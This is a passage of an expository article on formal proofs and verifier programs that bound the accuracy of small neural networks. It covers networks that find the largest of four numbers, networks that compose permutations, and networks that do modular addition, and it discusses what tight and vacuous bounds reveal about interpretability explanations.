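To see why, pick one wrong answer, and let v be the amount by which copying a number favours that wrong answer over the correct one. Let w be the number's attention before the shares are made to add up to 1. The wrong answer's lead through the head is then Σwv / Σw. Take these made-up values, and ignore positions for now:

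| Number | w | v |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10 | −20 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 | 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 10 |

The three sequences then give:

- 17, 17, 42, 8: −80 / 15 = −5.3
- 3, 17, 42, 8: −130 / 14 = −9.3
- 3, 3, 42, 8: −180 / 13 = −13.8

The mixed sequence's numerator, −130, is halfway between −80 and −180, and its denominator, 14, is halfway between 15 and 13. The formula guarantees this for any values, so the mixed sequence's fraction must lie between the other two. The direct path adds the same amount to all three sequences because they share a last number and a largest number. So if the wrong answer trails in both pure sequences, it also trails in the mixed one. Gross and colleagues describe this as a form of convexity, and C applies the test to every wrong answer.

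Order still matters slightly, because some positions receive more attention than others. Instead of trying every arrangement, C tries only two, placing the third number in the positions that receive the most attention and then in those that receive the least. C applies a separate pessimal ablation to the "place" table, adding its worst entry regardless of where the attention goes.

C then goes through each combination of largest number, last number, third number and number of copies of the third number. There are 178,816 of these combinations, about 94 times fewer than there are sequences. C also calculates the five tables once and reuses them, which saves much more computation.

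C then counts the real sequences that the successful checks cover. For example, there are 3 × 42² = 5,292 sequences that end in 8, contain 42 once, and have two other numbers below 42, since the 42 can go in any of three positions. C tests each of the 42 possible values for those other numbers. If 40 of them pass, the network must be right on every sequence made from those 40, and C adds 3 × 40² = 4,800 to its total. It counts the remaining 492 as wrong. C keeps a separate total for each group of inputs, so a bound for a different input distribution only requires reweighting the groups.

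Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (here, the 64 possible numbers). On average it guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% with about 34 million (2²⁵) operations, four million times fewer than brute force. If guaranteed accuracy rose in a straight line between the two extremes, the same amount of computation would guarantee only about 0.00002%.

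The advantage increases with longer sequences, because the number of operations no longer grows exponentially with their length. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks to pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The cubic proof guaranteed accuracy of at least 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, in under two minutes. For 20 numbers it needs about 2²⁹ operations, only 16 times as many as for four. The bound gets looser with length, since true accuracy was about 99.5% for 20 numbers.

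### Proofs that check only pairs

To run in less than cubic time, C has to avoid looping over every combination of three numbers. This requires more of the explanation, in particular the claim that attention rises steadily with a number's size.

If the smaller numbers are far enough below the maximum, it hardly matters which numbers they are. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, full attention to a smaller number would typically favour the worst wrong answer by about 43. A number just below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, so its effect is around 13. The effect falls to about 1.1 for a number three below the maximum and about 0.3 for a number four below. Full attention to the maximum usually produces a margin of at least 7, which easily outweighs these last two effects.

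C therefore uses a minimum gap, g, typically between 1 and 5. For each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers, it checks one worst case that covers every choice of smaller numbers at least g below the largest. C counts a sequence as wrong if any smaller number is closer than that, which rules out about 6.9% of all sequences in that network before any other loss.

The gaps illustrate the difference between finding a proof and checking it. The simplest way to find the best gaps takes longer than brute force, although Gross and colleagues think it would be easy to speed up. Once found, the gaps are a table of numbers inside the proof, and C can check them quickly. For a network this small, finding and checking a short proof may therefore take more effort than testing every input.

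### The mean+diff trick

Even with the gaps, checking every combination of last number, largest number and wrong answer would again take 64³ steps, because the margin over a wrong answer depends on both the last number (through the direct path) and the largest number (through copying). C could find the worst case for the direct path and for copying separately, but then it might combine the direct path's effect on one wrong answer with copying's effect on another.

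This small example uses made-up values and has two wrong answers (A and B), two possible last numbers (p and q), and two possible largest numbers (r and s). Each entry is a contribution to the correct answer's margin over A or B.

| Wrong answer | Direct path, last number p | Direct path, last number q | Direct path, mean | Copying, largest number r | Copying, largest number s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
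| A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | −9 | −5 | −7 | 12 | 13 |

The true worst margin is 2, which occurs with A when the last number is p and the largest is r. With B, the margin is at least −9 + 12 = 3. The network is therefore right in every case. But a proof that takes the worst case of each path separately adds the lowest entry for the direct path, −9, to the lowest for copying, 1. The sum is −8, so the proof has to count all these inputs as wrong.

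The direct path varies a lot between A and B but much less between p and q. So C can move its mean for each wrong answer over to the copying side, and leave only the deviations behind:

1. Add the means to the copying entries. This gives 3 and 4 for A, and 5 and 6 for B, with a minimum of 3.
2. Subtract the means from the direct path's entries. This gives −1 and 1 for A, and −2 and 2 for B, with a minimum of −2.
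3. Add the two minimums. The guaranteed margin is 3 − 2 = 1.

The result is slightly below the true value of 2, but it is positive, so the proof can count these inputs as right. In general, if f(x, y) is the direct path's contribution for last number x and wrong answer y, g(y, z) is copying's contribution for largest number z, and f̄(y) is the mean of f over x, then:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − f̄(y)]

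No step uses x and z together, so C needs only tables of pairs. The inequality holds for any tables, because f̄(y) is added once and subtracted once. The bound is good because f varies little with x, but the proof doesn't depend on this. If f varied a lot with x, the bound could be worse than the one from separate minimums.

Gross and colleagues call this the mean+diff trick and use it for attention as well as the direct path. It raises the guaranteed accuracy of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations, 2²¹. The gain is smaller on longer sequences. When the task is to find the largest of 20 numbers, the guaranteed accuracy rises only from 48.6% to 56.1%.

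### Compressing the tables

The sub-cubic proof still calculates the score, copy and direct tables in full by multiplying the weight matrices they come from. Other versions avoid some of this work by replacing a table with its one or two strongest patterns, which are quick to calculate, and bounding the remainder.

C limits the leftover part by bounding how much its entries can differ within a row, because only differences between scores or between logits affect the answer. Gross and colleagues compute this bound with an inequality that avoids multiplying the matrices. Suppose a row of the first matrix is (0.5, −0.2), and the largest differences within the two rows of the second matrix are 4 and 10. Entries in the corresponding row of the product then differ by at most 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. They may differ by much less, since the two contributions can cancel.

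This choice affects the bound as much as the explanation does. With the inequality, compressing the direct path gives a bound of 63.3%. With a cruder limit that uses only singular values, the same compression guarantees about 0.0003%, or some 57 sequences out of 16.8 million. Both proofs express the same view of the network, so a low bound may only mean that nobody has found a good way to limit the error term, not that the explanation is wrong.

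The table below gives averages over the 151 networks for the main types of proof. In the growth formulas, v is the vocabulary size (64), k is the sequence length (4) and d is the network width (32).

| Proof | Growth of cost | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | v³k² | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
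| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Compressed attention | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Compressed direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 63.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Both compressed | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 61.0% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Attention compressed further | v²k² + vd + v²d | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
| Attention compressed further, direct path compressed | v²k² + vd + v²d | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

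The bound drops sharply in the last two rows, where C approximates the attention matrices one by one and the worst-case errors compound. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proofs: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic proofs. Each sub-cubic proof combines one of ten ways of handling the leftover attention with one of five ways of handling the direct path, with or without mean+diff.

The compressed versions don't take fewer operations here. All the sub-cubic proofs take between 2²¹ and 2²² operations, and compressing attention alone slightly raises the count. The formulas suggest that compression would reduce the count for networks with much larger vocabularies, but in these experiments the extra compression mostly lowers the bound.

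### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting its unexplained dimensions. These are the numbers that would still be needed to describe the network completely if the structure built into the proof were exactly right. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary function from 64⁴ sequences to 64 logits each, which takes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof relies on the five tables, which together hold 12,800 numbers, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two.

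Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tend to be shorter, and Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive. Part of the correlation follows from the definition, because the unexplained dimensions are the values that C has to go through one by one. The sub-cubic proofs in the table differ by at most a factor of about two, so most of the trend comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs.

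They also tested whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound when the length of the proof stays the same. Some proofs treat the score table as a single pattern. That description is closer to the truth in some of the 151 networks than in others, and the ratio of the first singular value to the second measures how close. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fitted line was:

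b/s̄ = 0.00020 × ratio + 0.44

with an R² of 0.41, meaning that the ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness. The ratio has a standard deviation of about 130 across networks, so a typical difference goes with only 2 or 3 percentage points of tightness. This type of proof also limits the leftover attention by its largest singular value, so it would be surprising if the two were unrelated. On longer sequences R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. The evidence supports a link between faithfulness and tightness, but a modest one.

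Across all 102 proofs, those that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as a case of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. Within one type of proof, a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. But researchers use more of the explanation to shorten proofs, and a shorter proof discards more detail. Brute force has the best bound and uses no understanding, so we can learn little about an explanation from its bound unless we also know how long the proof is.

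Gross made a stronger claim to Filan, that reasonably short proofs are impossible to get without understanding. In the experiments, understanding helped the researchers shorten their proofs, and they got stuck on a part of the network they couldn't explain. This is consistent with Gross's claim, but it doesn't rule out finding a short proof by other means.

Working on a proof can also add something to the explanation. When Gross and colleagues replaced every row of the direct table with the average row, the bounds barely changed, which shows that the direct path depends little on the last number. However, they acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

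### What the method has not yet managed

Gross and colleagues could not compress the copying step. For attention and the direct path, C can still guarantee something without multiplying out the matrices. For the copy table, they found no limit on the error that takes little computation, which is why the term v²d appears in every sub-cubic row above. Attention is easier because one pattern, the size of a number, explains nearly all of it. Copying has to keep 64 numbers distinct while passing them through only 32 dimensions. The networks do this well enough to be right almost every time, but the researchers could describe how only by listing the whole table.

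Another gap is that Q is about exact real numbers, whereas C and the trained networks use floating-point numbers, which are rounded. A complete proof would have to bound the rounding errors as well. Gross and colleagues expect that existing techniques can do this, but leave it to future work. They write out the argument for the cubic proof in full, but only sketch parts of the argument for the sub-cubic proofs.

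It is unclear whether the method can work on more realistic networks. The networks in this study have one layer and no MLP, and they perform a task that one line of ordinary code could do. Gross and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They think proofs are hard to write mostly because the networks are hard to understand, so progress depends on better interpretability.

Another obstacle is that researchers had to design each proof by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up with Gross as a co-author, outlines a way to automate this. A crosscoder is an auxiliary network that learns to describe the activations in all layers of a model as combinations of features from one shared list, with only a few features active at a time. These features can serve as the explanation. The proof first calculates how well the model would perform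 if the crosscoder's description were exact, then limits how far the real activations can be from that description. It does so layer by layer:

error after layer l ≤ K × error after layer l − 1 + new error in layer l

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs.

The same procedure would work for any model with a trained crosscoder, so nobody would have to devise a new proof for each task. The follow-up tested parts of it on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. The bounds were somewhat informative within a single MLP layer, but the error terms for the whole model were so large that they made its bound vacuous. The procedure isn't yet practical for large models.

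## Can a proof show that an explanation is incomplete?

The max-of-four transformers had only one serious explanation. For another small network, two research teams published conflicting explanations. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third, then uses verifier programs to compare it with one of the earlier two.

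### Multiplying permutations

The network learns to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. Take the row A, B, C, D, E. Swapping the first two objects and then reversing the row gives E, D, C, A, B. Reversing first and then swapping gives D, E, C, B, A, so the order matters. In both cases, a single permutation has the same effect as the two steps. Every permutation also has an inverse, which undoes it. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a group. The group of all 120 permutations of five objects is S5.

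The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to output xy, the permutation you get by doing y and then x. There are 120² = 14,400 possible pairs, and the training set covers 40% of them. The remaining pairs are new combinations of permutations the network has already seen, so it can get them right only by learning the rule, as *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) notes of the same task.

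The network has a single layer of 128 neurons between input and output. The logit of a candidate answer z is

logit(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ outᵢ(z) · ReLU(leftᵢ(x) + rightᵢ(y))

Each neuron therefore amounts to three lists of 120 numbers, one for each of the two inputs and one for the output. An explanation has to account for the numbers in these lists and how the neurons work together.

### Matrices or cosets?

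The first explanation uses representation theory, which represents the members of a group as matrices. A representation ρ gives each permutation a matrix so that multiplying matrices matches combining permutations: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). For three objects, we can put the objects at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation is then a rotation or reflection of the plane, given by a 2×2 matrix. Four objects can go at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and five can go at points in four-dimensional space that are all the same distance apart. The 4×4 matrices for five objects form the standard representation of S5. A simpler one, the sign representation, gives each permutation a single number, +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. S5 has seven irreducible representations, which are those that don't split into smaller ones.

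*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that the network looks up ρ(x) and ρ(y), computes the product ρ(x)ρ(y)ρ(z⁻¹), and uses the sum of its diagonal entries as the logit of z. This sum is highest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when z = xy. In the paper's main network, the sums for the standard and sign representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss.

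This explanation leaves out how the network multiplies the matrices. Each neuron only adds two numbers and applies a ReLU, and it isn't obvious how 128 such neurons would compute a matrix product.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, they found that each neuron sorts permutations into a few classes, called cosets, and gives every permutation in a class the same value.

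Suppose a neuron tests whether xy moves the object in place 1 to place 5. It does exactly when the place to which y moves the object is the same as the place from which x fills place 5. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the left value is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 depending on one of these places, and the right value is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 depending on the other, so the sum is zero only when the places match. If the neuron fires, xy can't move the object from place 1 to place 5, so the output weights favour the permutations that don't. The ReLU also outputs zero for mismatches with a negative sum, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can detect those. Together, tests for all 25 combinations of starting and finishing places identify a single permutation.

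In 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six objects, more than 99% of neurons showed the pattern to some degree, and most showed it almost perfectly. But as Wu and colleagues point out, many different values would cancel when the places match. If the sums were also close to zero for many mismatches, the network would perform badly, and the coset explanation doesn't rule this out. It also hardly restricts the output weights and leaves out the bias. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this disagreement to argue that researchers need explicit criteria for choosing between explanations.

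### Vectors that the group permutes

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. Up to scaling, they found:

left(x) = a · ρ(x⁻¹)b

right(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′

out(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

Here x⁻¹ is the inverse of x, and the dot is the dot product, which measures how far one vector extends in the direction of another. For the standard representation, b and b′ are each one of the five evenly spaced points, and a is a direction that all the neurons in the circuit share. Each of the 25 pairs of b and b′ has its own neuron, or several neurons that together act as one.

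The formulas account for both earlier findings. The matrix ρ(x⁻¹) moves b to one of the five points, so the left list can contain only five different values, one for each coset. The values are also combinations of the entries of a representation's matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues prove that any list with both properties must have this form, so for a single list, the new explanation only combines the two old ones. It adds the relationship between a neuron's three lists, the shared direction a, and the complete set of pairs.

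These additions explain why the correct answer gets the highest logit. Suppose the five points have heights 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, where a point's height is its position along a. For a candidate answer z, let w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹, a permutation that leaves every point in place only if z is the correct answer, xy. Adding up the 25 neurons gives z a logit equal to a constant minus a penalty, which is proportional to the total height gained by the points that w moves upwards. The penalty is zero for the correct answer and positive for any other, because w then moves at least one point upwards. The penalty for a wrong answer is smallest when w swaps two neighbouring points, which raises one of them by 2, and this smallest penalty is the circuit's margin.

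A separate circuit tracks whether permutations are even or odd. It needs only two neurons, and the bias cancels their leftover term.

S5 has two irreducible representations with 4×4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues could not say why networks learned the standard one much more often. The new explanation accounts for this difference. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other, because the smallest set of vectors that the group permutes has five members in the standard representation and ten in the other.

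Later theory supports part of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, with its three lists aligned. The theorem covers networks that square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU and train on every pair. It doesn't establish that the vectors form a small set that the group permutes.

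### The four steps of the verifier

In the max-of-four proofs, the explanation shaped the design of the program. Here, it is a separate input. The verifier program receives the network's weights and a label for each neuron, which gives the neuron's representation and vectors. It then takes four steps:

1. Build an idealised model from the labels, with weights that follow the formulas exactly.
2. Find a lower limit for the idealised model's margin on each input pair.
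3. Find an upper limit for the distance between the idealised logits and the real ones.
4. Count the pairs where the margin is greater than the distance. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

The distance for a pair is

distance = largest error on any wrong answer + (idealised logit of xy − real logit of xy)

The program can require a margin smaller than twice the largest error by calculating the error on the correct answer exactly, including its sign. This takes little computation because it involves only one answer. If the scores of the wrong answers are off by at most 0.9 and the real network scores the correct answer 0.5 higher than the idealised model does, the margin must be more than 0.4 rather than 1.8.

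Brute force computes 120 logits for each of 14,400 pairs, and each logit is a sum over 128 neurons. With m neurons and |G| permutations, the number of multiplications grows as m|G|³, and here it is about 221 million. Steps 2 and 3 would each take as long if the program ran the idealised model on every pair, so both need a shortcut.

Step 2 uses the symmetry of the idealised logits, which depend only on w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. Changing x or y changes which answer z goes with each w, but not the logit for that w. Every input pair therefore has the same 120 logits in a different order, and the correct answer is always the one for which w is the identity. The margin is therefore the same for all 14,400 pairs, and the program can compute it by running the idealised model on a single pair.

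For step 3, let h be the list of 128 neuron activations for an input pair, and let h̃, õut and b̃ias be the idealised versions of the activations, output weights and bias. The length ‖v‖ of a list v is the square root of the sum of its squares. The error on any answer is then at most

max ‖out(z) − õut(z)‖ × ‖h‖ + max ‖õut(z)‖ × ‖h − h̃‖ + max |bias(z) − b̃ias(z)|

where each maximum is over all answers z. The program computes the maximums once and the lengths that involve h once per pair, so it never has to go through every combination of pair and answer. The cost falls to m|G|², or about 1.8 million multiplications for each such calculation.

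However, the inequality does not account for cancellation. Suppose two output weights are off by 0.1 and −0.1, and both neurons have an activation of 3. The two errors cancel exactly, but the product of the lengths is about 0.14 × 4.24 = 0.6, so the program has to allow for an error of 0.6.

### Why the program cannot trust the explanation

Like the max-of-four programs, this verifier must be sound, meaning that its bound must be valid even when the explanation is false. If the verifier used the labels without checking them, someone could get a perfect bound by labelling a bad network as a perfect one.

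The program therefore checks that the group permutes each set of vectors, that a is the same throughout a circuit, and that every pair of vectors counts equally. These checks establish that the idealised model has the symmetry that step 2 relies on. Step 3 separately checks how closely the real network resembles that model. If the labels are false, the idealised model is far from the network and the bound is low.

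Because the proofs are sound, researchers can also search freely for good labels. Wu and colleagues found the vectors with an automatic clustering method that often failed, so they ran it several times on each network and kept the labels that gave the highest bound. Picking the best of several attempts is harmless here because every attempt gives a valid bound, though it would be suspect with an ordinary score. Gross told Filan that proofs could therefore serve as a target for automated interpretability systems, which could not get a good result by cheating.

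### Results on 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. Brute force gave an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. The verifier based on permuted vectors took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 50.4%. The formulas for their running times differ by a factor of 120, but the verifier is only about three times faster because the formulas leave out constant factors that matter for a group this small. The 0.75 seconds excludes the time spent finding the labels.

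Most of the individual bounds were far from the average. The bound was near 100% for about half of the networks, including 45 with at least 95%, and 0% for most of the others.

Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds and found two ways they departed from the explanation. In some, the neurons differed in their direction a. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poor solution. In others, some pairs of b and b′ had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that the neurons in these networks approximate the full sum by a kind of numerical integration. Either fault breaks the symmetry, so the verifier can't prove a useful bound, however accurate the network is.

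At least one of the faults was present in 45 networks. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall average, so the faulty networks must have had bounds of almost exactly 0%. This means that every network with a bound of at least 95% had neither fault, and that ten of the 55 networks with neither fault had bounds below 95%.

The coset verifier gave 0% for every network. It builds its idealised model by averaging each neuron's values within each coset. Since the explanation doesn't specify how strongly neurons fire when the places don't match, the verifier uses the weakest response that occurs on any such input. The idealised models still had positive margins, but the distances were much larger. A bias would have made the distances larger still, so Wu and colleagues trained separate networks without a bias for this test, but the bounds were still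 0%.

### What a tight bound shows, and what a vacuous one doesn't

A tight bound is strong evidence for the explanation as well as for the network's accuracy. The distance in step 3 depends on how closely the activations and output weights match the idealised ones. A network that reached the same answers by a different method would normally have different activations, making the distance too large for a tight bound. Labels that copied the real weights would bring the distance to zero, but the copy would lack the exact symmetry, so checking its margin would take as long as brute force. A bound that is both tight and quick to compute is therefore hard to get from a wrong explanation.

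It can still leave things out. Wu and colleagues tried to adapt the method to bound the networks' loss, and got no meaningful bounds.

A vacuous bound is much harder to interpret. The explanation may be false, or it may be true but missing a detail that the proof needs. It may also be good enough, with the fault lying in how the researchers turned it into a proof or in their failure to find the right labels. In the max-of-four study, replacing one inequality with a cruder one made a useful bound vacuous.

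A bound of 0% can reveal little about an explanation. The coset explanation got 0%, as a meaningless one would have, even though it correctly describes an important pattern in all the networks that Wu and colleagues examined. They acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Turning an informal explanation into a program also takes judgement, and they wrote both the coset verifier and the one for their own explanation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites this work as showing that more detailed explanations give better bounds. The results fit that claim, but a better coset proof might narrow the gap between the two explanations' bounds.

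None of these proofs shows that an explanation is incomplete. Each one proves a lower limit on accuracy, and 0% is a true lower limit for any network. The evidence of incompleteness came from inspecting the networks with poor bounds. Of the 55 networks with bounds below 95%, 45 had at least one of two faults. Wu and colleagues identified the faults by studying these failures, so the count isn't an independent test. The bounds were still useful for deciding which networks to inspect, since neither fault is visible in a network's accuracy and the neurons in all 100 networks fitted both of the earlier explanations.

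The explanation also covers fewer networks on some other groups. For the 24 permutations of four objects, 48% of networks had one of the faults, and for the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% did.

### Interventions that another algorithm also passes

Stander and colleagues tested the coset explanation by altering trained networks and comparing the results with their predictions. For example, the explanation predicts that reversing the signs of both the left and right values would do no harm, because all that matters is whether they sum to zero. Reversing just one should severely hurt performance, because matching values would no longer cancel. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then detect every mismatch. All these predictions were correct.

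Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of this group are the whole group and the one containing only 0. The group therefore has no useful cosets, so the coset explanation cannot be true of these networks.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
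| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the left and right values | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. The modulo-53 networks were less accurate to begin with because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time.

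Stander and colleagues considered the absolute-value result particularly telling because the matrix explanation doesn't predict it. Wu and colleagues explain it differently. ReLU(t) equals half of t plus half of |t|. In their circuit, the halves of t add up to zero across the neurons, so only the halves of |t| affect the answer. Replacing ReLU(t) with |t| doubles that contribution, which increases the confidence of a network that is already right.

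These results show that the tests can't distinguish the coset explanation from at least one other algorithm, but not that the explanation is false for S5. If reversing both signs had ruined the S5 networks, that would have been strong evidence against the coset explanation, but passing the tests is only weak evidence for it. Proofs can provide strong evidence for an explanation but only weak evidence against it, and Wu and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary.

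## Can the approximation error of a nonlinear layer be bounded?

The verifier for permutation networks saved work on the output weights, but it still had to compute all 128 neuron activations for each of the 14,400 input pairs. The proofs about the largest of four numbers avoided this computation only because those transformers have no MLP layer. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to bound what a ReLU layer does on all inputs without running it on each one.

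### Why ReLU layers resist compression

Linear layers are easy to compress because k matrices of size m × m multiply into a single m × m matrix, which has only m² entries however large k is. The max-of-four proofs used this to reduce a whole transformer to five tables.

A ReLU between the matrices prevents this, because the layer acts as a different matrix depending on which neurons are above zero. Describing the stack may then take all km² weights.

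We can always run the layer on every input, but the work grows with the number of inputs times the number of weights. Yip and colleagues aimed for work that grows with their sum. They could hardly do better, since proving anything about a network requires reading its weights at least once.

### Clocks and pizzas

Their test case was addition modulo 59, in which 40 + 30 leaves a remainder of 11.

Researchers already had a good description of such networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a transformer that adds modulo 113. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock, and adds their angles. A full turn changes nothing, so the remainder takes care of itself. If each step from one number to the next turns the circle by an angle k, the logit of answer c for inputs a and b is proportional to

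cos(k(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is correct. The network uses five circles with different values of k, and together they explain 95% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues measured what the MLP layer's 512 neurons produce, but did not derive it from the weights.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different formula in transformers whose attention is held constant. These networks can't multiply the two inputs together, as the clock algorithm requires. They can only average the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle, and the answer depends on which "pizza slice" the midpoint is in. The logit is proportional to

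|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. Different circles have different opposite pairs, so using several circles helps. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, but the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the remaining logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

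Researchers disagree about whether trained networks ever use the clock algorithm. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of transformer and found that, in each, the inputs to the neurons for one circle formed the flat disc that averaging produces. They conclude that the clock circuit is theoretically possible but does not arise naturally.

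### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The main network that Yip and colleagues studied has constant attention and 512 neurons, and it is right on all 3,481 input pairs. It uses four circles, with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. A frequency of 12 means that each step covers 12/59 of a full turn, so k = 2π × 12/59. For each circle, the network does the following:

1. It turns a and b into the points (cos ka, sin ka) and (cos kb, sin kb).
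2. It averages them. The midpoint is cos(k(a − b)/2) times the point at angle k(a + b)/2, which is half the angle it needs.
3. The MLP layer doubles the angle to k(a + b).
4. The output weights compare this with the angle kc of each possible answer.

Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the third step only by running every input. To explain it, Yip and colleagues looked at the angles in the weights. Almost every neuron works mainly with one frequency, and it responds most strongly to midpoints in a particular direction, given by an angle φ called its phase. The neuron's output weights follow a cosine wave too, with almost exactly twice the phase. Leaving out the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every neuron on a circle, the circle's contribution to the logit of c is therefore

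Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)) · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ is the neuron's overall strength. If we treat wᵢ as a width and the rest as a height, each neuron supplies the area of one rectangle. The phases are spread around the circle, so the rectangles roughly fill the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU(cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. The result can be derived in four steps:

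1. Let θ = φ + k(a + b)/2 and δ = k(a + b − c). The curve repeats after a full turn, so the limits can stay the same, and the integrand becomes ReLU(cos θ) · cos(2θ − δ).
2. The ReLU is zero wherever cos θ is negative. What remains is cos θ · cos(2θ − δ), with θ running from −π/2 to π/2.
3. Expand cos(2θ − δ) into cos 2θ cos δ + sin 2θ sin δ. The sine term cancels between θ and −θ, which leaves cos δ times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ.
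4. Since cos θ cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), that integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

If cos(k(a − b)/2) is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the circle and the cosine inside the ReLU changes sign. Shifting φ by half a turn restores the sign and shifts 2φ by a full turn, so the integral is the same.

### From a slope to a bound

The idealised model has infinitely many neurons, and the error term is the difference between the area under the curve and the total area of the rectangles. Yip and colleagues first split ReLU(x) into x/2 and |x|/2. The x/2 half is linear, so it can be stored in a table, and its integral is zero. They bound the error for the other half. Without the constant ½, its curve is

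h(φ) = |cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)| · cos(kc + 2φ)

and the area under it is (4/3) cos(k(a + b − c)).

The slope of this curve is never larger than 2 in absolute value. By the product rule, the absolute value of the slope is at most sin u cos v + 2 cos u sin v, for some angles u and v between 0 and π/2. This is at most 2(sin u cos v + cos u sin v) = 2 sin(u + v), which is at most 2.

At a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most 2x. Put the rectangles side by side in order of phase, with their widths scaled to fill the circle. If a rectangle extends a distance l to the left of its phase and r to the right, its error is at most l² + r². For a centred rectangle of width 0.06, this is 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018. (If the phase falls outside its own rectangle, the limit is the difference between the squared distances to the two edges.)

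The output phase, ψ, is only approximately 2φ. A cosine is never steeper than 1, so this adds at most the width times |ψ − 2φ| for each neuron:

total error ≤ Σᵢ (lᵢ² + rᵢ²) + Σᵢ wᵢ |ψᵢ − 2φᵢ|

Neither sum contains a, b or c, because the slope limit holds for every curve of this form. One pass over the neurons therefore covers all 205,379 combinations of two inputs and a possible answer. The work of computing the sums is roughly proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs.

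Because h repeats every half turn, Yip and colleagues also tighten the bound by folding the circle in half. The neurons from one side then fall between those from the other, so the rectangles become half as wide.

### How tight is the bound?

The table gives each error as a share of the average size of the integral, which is about 0.85.

| Frequency | True relative error | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|
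| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
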